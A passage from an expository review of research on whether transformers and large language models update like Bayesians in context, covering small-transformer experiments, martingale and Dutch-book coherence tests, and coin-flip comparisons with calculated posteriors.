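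For example, suppose ΔC is 6. If the loss term is 2 early in training, η is −4 and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.02. If further training raises the loss term to 10, the weight becomes 0.98. Training on more tasks delays the switch to memorizing, because the memorizing predictor has more to store and its advantage in loss shrinks.

The model has three free parameters, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the networks' forecasts at some combinations of N and D, and the model also predicted the forecasts at other combinations. On average, it explained 97% of the variation in the networks' forecasts for linear regression. Its agreement with the networks averaged 0.92 in classification, and its rank correlation with them averaged 0.97 in the urn task. These figures are for sequences from the training tasks, not new tasks. The fit also doesn't show that training actually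 weighs strategies this way. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Carroll and colleagues derived a fairly similar formula from different assumptions.

Raventós and colleagues reported that with many tasks, further training only brings a network closer to ridge, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks in the urn task drift slowly towards memorizing even at high diversity. By Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time until a network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks and can become practically infinite. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found might therefore depend partly on when they stopped training. However, the last two switches that Wurgaft and colleagues measured did not closely match the formula, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

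Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That seems right, provided the experimenter fixes the candidate priors beforehand, as both groups did. Otherwise, almost any single forecast could count as Bayesian, because some prior would produce it.

### Recovering the posterior behind a forecast

Different posteriors can lead to the same forecast. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives the next flip a 0.5 chance of heads, and so does someone who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) distinguishes such cases by sampling long continuations from a network's own forecasts. Nearly every continuation would have about 50% heads in the first case, while in the second about half would settle near 25% and half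 near 75%. The distribution of these frequencies approximates the posterior implied by the forecasts, or the implied prior if the continuations start from an empty prompt.

Aswadi and colleagues trained a network on coins with uniformly distributed biases and recovered a nearly uniform prior from it. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 flips, the recovered posterior closely followed the exact one, which has a mean of 6/34, or 0.18. They also applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. They again found both the task threshold and transient generalization. The method relies on the network's forecasts being exchangeable, or on a similar property for Markov chains, which may hold only approximately in a trained network.

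### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tried to rule out memorization. They built tasks, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, with far too many possibilities for a small network to store. In one task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings. The correct forecast for a new input divides the probability equally among the outputs that have not yet appeared.

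Agarwal and colleagues scored forecasts by their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals log₂ n bits when n outcomes are equally likely. If five equally likely outputs remain, the correct entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The entropy of forecasts from a transformer with 2.67 million weights was off by 0.003 bits on average. Very different forecasts can have the same entropy, so the researchers also compared the full distributions and found an average KL divergence of about 0.001 bits.

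There are too many matchings for the model to store, but it can solve the task with a simple rule, which is to exclude every output that has appeared and treat the rest as equally likely. Success shows that training found the right rule for this task, but it shows little about updating in general.

A harder task uses hidden Markov models with five unseen states. Each sequence starts with a header that encodes the probability of each move between states and of each symbol in each state. To track the hidden state, the network has to allow for a possible change of state before each symbol, then update on the symbol itself. For example, suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. The probability of holding the first coin is 0.75, and there is a 10% chance of a swap before the next flip. Allowing for the swap lowers the probability of holding the first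 coin to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If the flip then lands heads, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.075), or 0.875.

The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50 symbols. The second error is nearly 400 times as large but still small, so what the network learned was not limited to the training length.

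Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, Mamba and plain feed-forward networks (MLPs). Mamba is a newer design that, like an LSTM, reads one token at a time, and its input controls what its memory keeps. The team added a recall task in which the network reads pairs of symbols and then has to give the partner of one of them.

| Architecture | Matching task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Recall task, accuracy |
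|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | about chance |

In the paper's interpretation, all the designs except the MLP can accumulate evidence about something fixed. Only Mamba and the transformer can carry a belief forward while the hidden state changes, and only the transformer can reliably look up an earlier item by its content.

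The transformer's error on the hidden Markov task is 0.049 bits in this comparison, about 650 times the 0.000075 bits reported elsewhere in the paper. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller model, but both models have about 2.7 million weights. Both errors are well below the LSTM's, but only the lower one comes close to supporting their claim of exact inference. The ranking of architectures also may not hold generally. Xie and colleagues found that an LSTM did better than a transformer on prompts generated by hidden Markov models, and Agarwal and colleagues say that other training settings might narrow the gaps.

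### A proposed attention mechanism

Agarwal and colleagues also describe how a transformer might carry out the update. An attention head computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for each position it can read. The more closely a key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the result. A feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately.

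In the first layer of the network trained on matchings, the keys for different symbols pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, which could let the network represent each hypothesis separately. Deeper in the network, the queries lined up increasingly with the keys of hypotheses that were still possible, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as eliminating the others. In the last layers, the attention outputs lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the correct forecast. Between 100,000 and 150,000 training steps, this curve stretched out and forecasts late in the sequence became more accurate, while the attention patterns hardly changed. The feed-forward layers seemed to do most of the numerical computation, with attention moving information to where it was needed.

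Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and removing one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head. The network therefore needs these parts, but this does not show that they do what the account proposes. The evidence that the keys are perpendicular is also weaker than the reported comparison suggests. The average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, where zero means exactly perpendicular, and Agarwal and colleagues give 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent random vectors in 192 dimensions should average about 0.058, so the trained keys may be hardly more perpendicular than random ones. Finding similar geometry in large language models would require separate study of their internals.

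### Choosing between kinds of rule

A Bayesian may also have to work out what kind of rule produced the data. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) extended the earlier work, which involved two of the same researchers, to this problem. In one task, half the sequences use an arbitrary matching of 16 numbers, and the other half use a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps around after 15.

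The first pair in a sequence is equally likely under either kind of rule. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair determines every later pair, but an arbitrary matching matches that rotation on the second pair only one time in 15. After two pairs that fit a rotation, the odds are 15 to 1 in favor of a rotation, a probability of 0.94. A third such pair multiplies the odds by 14, which raises the probability to 0.995.

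A small transformer learned this well when each number always had the same token, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits, and a larger one with 152 million weights reached 0.005 bits. When Dalal and colleagues gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and listed those meanings in a header, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and it was still 1.17 bits in a network with 316 million weights. These networks had learned to exclude outputs already used, but not to recognize a rotation. A separate network learned to read the header perfectly, but another, trained to read the header and then add, got only 18.6% of its answers right, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the two steps.

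Changing symbols did no harm when the rule needed no arithmetic. For example, the error was 0.009 bits for a rule that joins the symbols in pairs, so that if *a* leads to *b*, then *b* leads to *a*. But the networks failed to learn rules of the form y = ax + b even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues did not try the gradual training schedule that had sped up learning of rotations, so a different training method might still succeed.

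These failures show that a trained network's predictions can differ greatly from the posterior predictive when the evidence is hard to compute, even if the network has far more weights than similar tasks require.

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), an independent study using different tasks, found a limit that larger networks did mostly overcome. In one task, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently. Which symbol stands for which pair is hidden and differs between sequences. After 1,024 symbols, the exact Bayesian forecast has a loss 0.038 bits per symbol higher than a forecast from the true probabilities. Two-layer transformers had an excess loss of 0.134 to 0.143 bits, slightly worse than a Bayesian forecast that ignores the paired structure. Eight-layer networks with more training reached 0.040 bits.

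Feder and Urbanke also checked whether a network goes wrong in the same way as a Bayesian with false assumptions. They trained transformers on 64 symbols with a fixed pairing, then scrambled the labels. A Bayesian who is certain of the original pairing cannot fit the scrambled sequences, however long they are. Feder and Urbanke used the training prior alone to calculate a long-run penalty of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the penalty was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for a two-layer transformer. This is stronger evidence of Bayesian behavior than a match on familiar data, where many good methods would give similar forecasts. The network stayed within the assumptions of its training data, unlike the networks of Raventós and colleagues, which had gone beyond a finite list of tasks.

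### From synthetic sequences to internet text

These experiments show that transformers can learn to update as Bayes' rule prescribes, at least on some tasks, but they cannot show that language models do. Each small network was trained on millions of sequences that were the same kind as its test sequences or closely related, whereas much internet text looks nothing like a series of draws from a fixed process. Accurate updating on coin flips may therefore do very little to reduce a language model's training loss.

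Dalal and colleagues gave five commercial language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the task in which symbols swap in pairs. The models' forecasts generally became more certain as evidence accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small network trained on the task. The measurements were rough because they used either the five most probable tokens or 20 sampled answers per question. The researchers also told the models only that the function was one-to-one, but scored them against an answer that assumed a prior probability of one half that the symbols swapped in pairs. A model that updated correctly from a much lower prior would also have scored badly.

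## Consistency tests that need no correct answer

Nobody knows a commercial language model's prior, but Bayes' rule constrains how a forecaster's predictions relate to one another, whatever the prior is. Researchers can therefore look for sets of predictions that no prior could produce.

### De Finetti's theorem

Exchangeability means the order of observations carries no information. Under a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. The third ordering has the same probability.

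Around 1930, Bruno de Finetti proved that if a series of flips is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely without losing that property, its probabilities must have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(θ) dθ

where k is the number of heads and π is some distribution over θ, the coin's chance of heads. This is the formula for a Bayesian with prior π. The series has to be one that could continue because short series can be exchangeable for other reasons. If someone draws both balls from an urn with one red and one black ball, the two possible orders are equally likely, but no mixture of coins gives zero probability to two reds and to two blacks.

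Anyone whose forecasts treat an endless series as exchangeable is forecasting like a Bayesian with some prior, even if nobody wrote that prior down. To show that a model is not Bayesian about such a series, a researcher must either find incoherence in its forecasts or fix a prior in advance and compare the forecasts with those it implies.

### Checking a forecast against later forecasts

After 2 heads in 3 flips, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 3/5, or 0.6. If the fourth flip lands heads, the forecast for the fifth rises to 4/6, and if it lands tails, the forecast falls to 3/6. The average of these later forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, equals the present forecast:

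0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

This is the martingale property. Someone who expects to hold a higher forecast after the next flip already has a reason to raise it now. Other rules give these results:

| Rule | After 2 heads in 3 | If heads next | If tails next | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, uniform prior | 0.600 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Observed frequency | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
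| Frozen forecast | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Halfway between 0.5 and observed frequency | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.573 |

Only the last rule fails. The frozen forecast passes although it uses no evidence and is wrong about almost every coin, so passing does not show that a forecaster is accurate or learning. Simple counting also passes, and its forecasts are almost the same as those of a Bayesian whose prior strongly favours coins that nearly always land the same way up.

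The martingale property is also weaker than exchangeability. A forecaster who starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and moves a tenth of the way towards each result satisfies the martingale property, but ends at 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads.

A language model's token probabilities meet part of the requirement automatically. If you average its forecasts for the fifth flip over both possible results of the fourth, you always get the probability it now assigns to heads on the fifth. But the model could now give heads a probability of 0.60 on the fourth flip and 0.65 on the fifth. If the flips are exchangeable, those two numbers must be equal, and martingale tests on language models check whether they are. A model that fails may be handling the evidence badly, or it may be giving some weight to hypotheses in which order matters, such as a coin whose bias changes.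 A Bayesian could also give weight to such hypotheses.

A common check on probabilities that a model states in words is the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell that person both tickets for 1.10 and pay out exactly 1. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per unit of total stake, which here is 0.10 on a stake of 2, or 0.05.

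### Martingale tests on coins, numbers and patients

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran the first systematic martingale test on language models. Their motivating example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company used a language model to predict the other 50 results, the predictions should not depend on whether the model started with patient 51 or patient 100.

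The researchers tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now at least three years old. Each prompt listed some observations and described them as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The observations were coin flips with a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 chance of heads, numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, or invented patient records in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7. The model then generated more observations one at a time, with its earlier outputs included in the input as if they were data. For the coins and numbers, the researchers collected 200 continuations per setting and shuffled the original observations each time.

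Their first statistic is the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be close to zero. The second compares neighbouring values with values further apart. Someone unsure of a coin's bias should expect any two future flips to match somewhat more often than if they knew the bias, and the distance between the flips should make no difference. Falck and colleagues counted a result as a failure if it fell outside the range containing 95% of results simulated from a Bayesian with a very spread-out prior. The choice of prior hardly mattered. In one coin setting with 50 observed flips, switching to a prior that strongly favoured tails moved the range by only about 0.0001.

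After 50 coin flips, most models passed both checks over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more common over the next 100 flips. The researchers had the models outside the GPT family generate 1,000 flips after 100 observed ones, and the generated flips kept drifting towards heads although the models had seen no new evidence.

The models did worse on numbers. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed within 50 generated values. GPT-3.5's values had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian who accepts the stated variance of 1 cannot produce values with a variance below 1 under any prior over the mean, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread. On the patient records, the researchers reported results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both failed.

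A third statistic measures how quickly uncertainty shrinks. For ordinary Bayesian models, the spread of the biases estimated from different continuations should roughly halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also too confident after a few flips. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the early confidence, but it would have kept the spread small later too. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

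Failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues use similar reasoning to justify focusing on short continuations and discarding outliers. The failures on numbers are harder to dismiss because they appeared within 50 values.

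Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. More precisely, their results count against Bayesian updating by a forecaster who accepts that the draws are independent. They stated this in the prompts, but a model trained on internet text may discount such a statement, because people who type out "random" coin flips usually make them up. As Falck and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem of Xie and colleagues, which treats text as the output of a hidden Markov model, also does not assume exchangeable examples.

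GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models in the set trained further to follow instructions. This fits the earlier point that such training may move forecasts away from the posterior predictive, though the models differed in other ways too. Training the smaller GPT-3 further on similar coin sequences and patient records brought it closer to the martingale property, but it still failed some checks.

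### Averaging over orderings

Language models often give different forecasts when the same observations appear in a different order, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this but argue that the failure may cost little. Their measure of the cost is the KL divergence between the Bayesian forecasts and the model's, which equals the model's expected extra logarithmic penalty if the Bayesian predictor's assumptions hold. At each step, the divergence splits into two parts:

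average KL over orderings = KL of the averaged forecast + ordering cost

For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.6 and a model gives 0.5 for one ordering of the evidence and 0.7 for another. The two forecasts diverge from the Bayesian one by 0.029 and 0.033 bits, an average of 0.031. The average of the two forecasts is 0.6, the same as the Bayesian forecast, so the whole 0.031 bits comes from the model's sensitivity to the order of the evidence.

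The ordering cost can't be negative, so averaging the forecasts never does harm. Because this is true of any predictor, however bad, the decomposition doesn't support the claim that language models are Bayesian on average. That claim depends on how close the actual forecasts come to the Bayesian ones.

Chlon and colleagues measured how far forecasts by Qwen2.5, an open model family, diverged from a Bayesian reference. After 256 random binary symbols, the divergence was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight version and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight version. For sequences with four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform forecast before scoring, which prevents very large penalties. The smaller model's average error in the probability of a binary symbol was about 0.04. This is small in absolute terms but not compared with the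 uncertainty the evidence leaves, since a Bayesian who has seen 256 flips of a fair coin has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.03 for the coin's bias.

After so many observations, the Bayesian forecast and the observed frequency nearly coincide, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequency as the forecast. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, by the largest margin after few observations, when the plug-in estimate gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. With four possible symbols, at least one was missing from every context with one observation and from 75% of those with 16. The models gave unseen symbols some probability, as a Bayesian would, which rules out the crudest form of counting. The comparison also included a method that adds one to every count, but this gives the same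 forecast as a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

The defence supports a weaker claim, that two models predict nearly as well as a Bayesian on simple random sequences. A user who supplies the evidence in one order gets the forecast for that order, not the average over orderings. Averaging also doesn't guarantee coherence, because the rule that forecasts halfway between 0.5 and the observed frequency ignores order and still fails the martingale check.

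### Asking the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and told it to answer repeatedly, one letter per line. At each step, they calculated the probability of every option from the model's token probabilities. The model gets no new information about the question, so each option's average probability over many runs should stay the same from step to step.

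The average forecast shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues suggest that the accumulated answers summarize the model's uncertainty and so steady its later forecasts. They also note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

A model could have even the full property and still be swayed by its own answers. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. The average share of red over many runs stays at one half, but a single run can easily end up 90% red. A model that similarly copied its earlier answers would pass the test while becoming more confident for no good reason.

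Kim and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the drift. The first was to ask the question several times in the usual way and put the answers into the prompt as a starting sequence. Five of these answers greatly reduced the early drift. The second was to train the model further with a penalty for inconsistency between its successive forecasts. They report that the methods reduced drift and improved calibration without lowering accuracy. However, a model could avoid the penalty by never changing its forecast, so lower drift after this training would not show that the model responds better to real evidence.

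### Tests on worded claims

A language model can itself supply the prior, the likelihood and the posterior. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, read them from token probabilities. In one of their examples, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The researchers measured the probability of each name before the evidence, the probability of the evidence after each name, and the probability of each name after the evidence. They then calculated

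expected update = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log (odds on Austen after the evidence) − log (odds on Austen before it)

For a perfect Bayesian, the two are always equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, or BCC, is the correlation between them, here over 6,460 combinations from ten categories. The models had no training beyond predicting text. In this table, the slope shows how much of the expected update a model made on average:

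| Model family | Weights, in billions | BCC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Across all the models, the BCC had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. But the BCC is itself a correlation and doesn't measure the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as much as it should could still have a perfect BCC. Even a model with the steepest slope in the table, 0.48, underreacts by a lot. If the evidence is four times as probable for an Austen reader and the odds start even, Bayes' rule gives Austen a probability of 0.80, while a model with that slope would give 0.66.

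The conclusion about model size depends on the measure. According to a summary by Riccardo Campanella, one of the researchers, an earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* used the average squared difference between the two updates and found that larger models deviated more from Bayes' rule. Imran and colleagues dropped that measure because a model that gives every token the same probability has an error of zero. The BCC has the opposite defect, since it can be high even when the updates are much too large or too small. Together, the results suggest that larger models more often get the direction and relative size of updates right, but they don't show that the updates are closer to the correct absolute size.

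Token probabilities conditionalize by construction, but they can still fail this test because it compares two different texts, one that gives the author first and one that gives the reading preference first. Under Bayes' rule, both texts contain the same pair of facts, but people may write them in one order more often for reasons of style. The BCC therefore partly measures whether sentence order affects a model's probabilities. *Are language models rational?* (2024) objects more broadly that a model's probabilities apply to words and are not degrees of belief in propositions. Imran and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether token probabilities capture the beliefs that would guide a model's actions.

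### Probabilities that a model states

Asking a model for a percentage avoids that objection, but the percentages are often incoherent. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested models on claims whose truth is unsettled and found that the models could not give coherent probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found systematic errors similar to those people make. When Zhu and Griffiths asked repeatedly about the same event, the answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale. An estimate based on a few random samples shows the same pattern, because its variance for N samples is p(1 − p)/N, which is largest at p = 0.5.

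The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that because a language model produces text according to the probabilities it gives to words, its stated probabilities are guaranteed to be incoherent and open to a Dutch book. For example, random sampling can lead a model to put the chance of rain at 60% half the time and 70% the other half, and the chance of no rain at 40% or 30%, also equally often. If a bookmaker asks the two questions separately, the answers add up to 100% only half the time. The final step in a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so ordinary sampling always leaves some chance of a mismatched answer.

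This is a strong argument against perfect coherence in separately sampled answers, but a weaker one against coherence in systems built from language models. In the rain example, the average answers are 65% and 35%, which add up to 100%, so a program that averaged many samples would remove the mismatch. A developer can also have the program always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness but not errors with other causes. Or the model can read its first answer before giving the second. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue but often not across dialogues. Also, an incoherence as small as a thousandth of a percentage point would rarely affect a decision.

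Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent over time. If a forecaster's upward revisions tend to be followed by downward ones, the forecaster is overreacting and could have predicted the second revision. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models overreacted to new data, mostly at the first step. Imran and colleagues found the opposite, underreaction, but the experiments used different models, kinds of evidence and measures of belief, so neither result describes language models in general.

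### The information processing gap

Arnold Zellner proposed in 1988 that one can judge an updating rule by how much information it preserves. Let q(H) be the probability that a forecaster gives to hypothesis H after the evidence, and p(H | E) the probability that Bayes' rule gives from the same forecaster's prior and likelihoods. The information lost is the KL divergence

Σ q(H) log [q(H) / p(H | E)]

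which is zero only if the forecaster follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a model's own prior and likelihoods imply a probability of 0.79 that the tea student has the ability, but the model reports 0.60. The loss is then 0.094, using natural logarithms. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) stresses that this special status of Bayes' rule follows from Zellner's choice of information measure.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. They call a model's deviation from the Bayesian update its information processing gap and compare several ways of having a model incorporate evidence into its beliefs. With some, the model's updates were nearly Bayesian, while with others it seemed to follow a learned heuristic.

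A small gap is not always informative. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models judged the evidence impossible under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives the other hypothesis a probability of 1 for almost any prior, so a model can match that result without weighing its prior against the evidence.

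Chen and colleagues also found that heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian ones. They take this to mean that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. For example, suppose a model assumes that a student with the tasting ability is right on 99% of cups, when the true figure is 75%. She gets four cups right and one wrong. Starting from a prior of 1/3, an exact calculation with the 99% figure lowers the probability that she has the ability to 0.13, because such a student should almost never make a mistake. With the true figure, the probability rises to 0.56. A model that skipped the calculation and reported 0.50, because four out of five is a fairly good score, would fail the consistency test but come much closer to the correct posterior.

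## Language models compared with a calculated posterior

A consistency test takes a model's likelihoods as given, whether or not they are correct. Researchers can instead set the likelihoods by choosing the process that produces the evidence. They then calculate the posterior and compare it with the model's probabilities after each new observation. The experiments on small transformers worked similarly, except that the training data supplied the prior. A language model already has an unknown prior from its own training, and stating a different one in the prompt may not replace it.

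One measure of the error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the posterior gives three hypotheses 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a coin, it is the gap between the two probabilities of heads. Researchers measure it at every step because a model that becomes nearly certain after one observation has overreacted, even if later evidence proves it right.

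### Coin flips as a text to continue

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models an unfinished sentence such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" being the next word. They tested Gemma-2, Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OLMoE, along with versions trained to follow instructions. They could not test GPT-4 or Claude because the method needs direct access to token probabilities.

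Averaged over 50 wordings of the prompt, every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change this. The models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever percentage the prompt specified. The instruction-trained versions followed the stated bias somewhat better, mainly when it was 0% or 100%.

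Example flips affected the forecasts more than statements of the coin's bias did. Three flips in the prompt brought the forecasts clearly closer to the true bias, though a gap remained even after 100. A Bayesian who trusted the prompt would respond more to the statement, because someone who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time learns nothing more about its bias from three flips. Larger models were no better at using the examples. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, the largest was mostly further from the target than the smaller ones.

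To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues gave the models 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads and the rest from one with a 0.25 chance. They compared the forecasts with those of a program that keeps a count *a* for heads and a count *b* for tails, and forecasts heads with probability a/(a + b). The starting counts represent the prior. At each flip the program applies

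a ← γa + h and b ← γb + t

where h is 1 and t is 0 if the flip landed heads, and the reverse if it landed tails. With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. A smaller γ shrinks the old counts before adding the new flip. Ordinary updating followed the general shape of the models' forecasts but did not match them. With γ below 1, the match was almost perfect in some cases.

After many flips, the newest one accounts for a share 1 − γ of the forecast, which gives a feel for the fitted values:

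| Model | Fitted γ | Share of the newest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-trained | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 0.47 | 53% |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-trained | 0.31 | 69% |

Most of the models discount earlier evidence heavily, although Gupta and colleagues describe the models' updates as local Bayesian updates with a slight discount. After 100 flips of a coin with a constant bias, an ordinary Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the newest flip a weight of about 1%. A forecaster with γ = 0.47 would never settle on the bias of a fair coin. Its forecasts would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for the Bayesian after 100 flips.

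They also conclude that the models' errors come mainly from skewed priors and not from faulty updates. Skewed priors could plausibly explain errors in the first few flips, but after 50 flips every fitted program retains less than 1% of its starting counts, so a skewed prior can't explain the errors that remain. Discounting old flips may still be reasonable when a coin could change, as this one did. A single sequence with a change in the middle can't show whether the models would discount old flips as heavily if the coin stayed the same.

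### Coin flips as a question to answer

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found less agreement with Bayes' rule. It adapted a 1960s psychology experiment in which people watched someone draw poker chips from one of two bags and judged after each draw which bag the chips came from. The study tested seven instruction-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights.

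In the coin task, the prompt described a coin of unknown bias, and each later message reported one more flip. At each measurement, the prompt also gave the totals so far and asked the model to predict the next flip by answering A or B. The researchers read the probabilities of the two letters, then swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results, in case the model preferred one letter. They ran 100 flips for each of three coins, with a 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 chance of heads. They compared the results with the posterior predictive probability of heads from a uniform prior, which is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips.

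The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to one half, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The larger models also separated the three coins more clearly.

A stronger prior could produce the smaller models' errors. After 25 heads in 100 flips, the uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.255, but a prior equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails gives 0.375. The overshooting is harder to explain this way, because a prior of this form centred on one half keeps the forecast between one half and the observed frequency. A forecast beyond the observed frequency requires a more unusual prior, such as one that allows only heavily biased coins.

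The question format may also explain the overshooting. Someone who believes that a coin has a 0.75 chance of heads, and wants to guess as many flips correctly as possible, should answer "heads" every time. Further training that rewards correct answers could teach a model to do the same. A probability of 0.95 on the letter for heads might then reflect a confident choice of the better guess, even if the model would put the chance of heads at 0.75 when asked for a percentage. The unfinished sentences that Gupta and colleagues used have less of this problem, because the best forecast of the next word in a record of flips is the posterior predictive. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions do not directly measure a model's beliefs. They relate the overshooting to other findings that training after the initial stage makes models overconfident.

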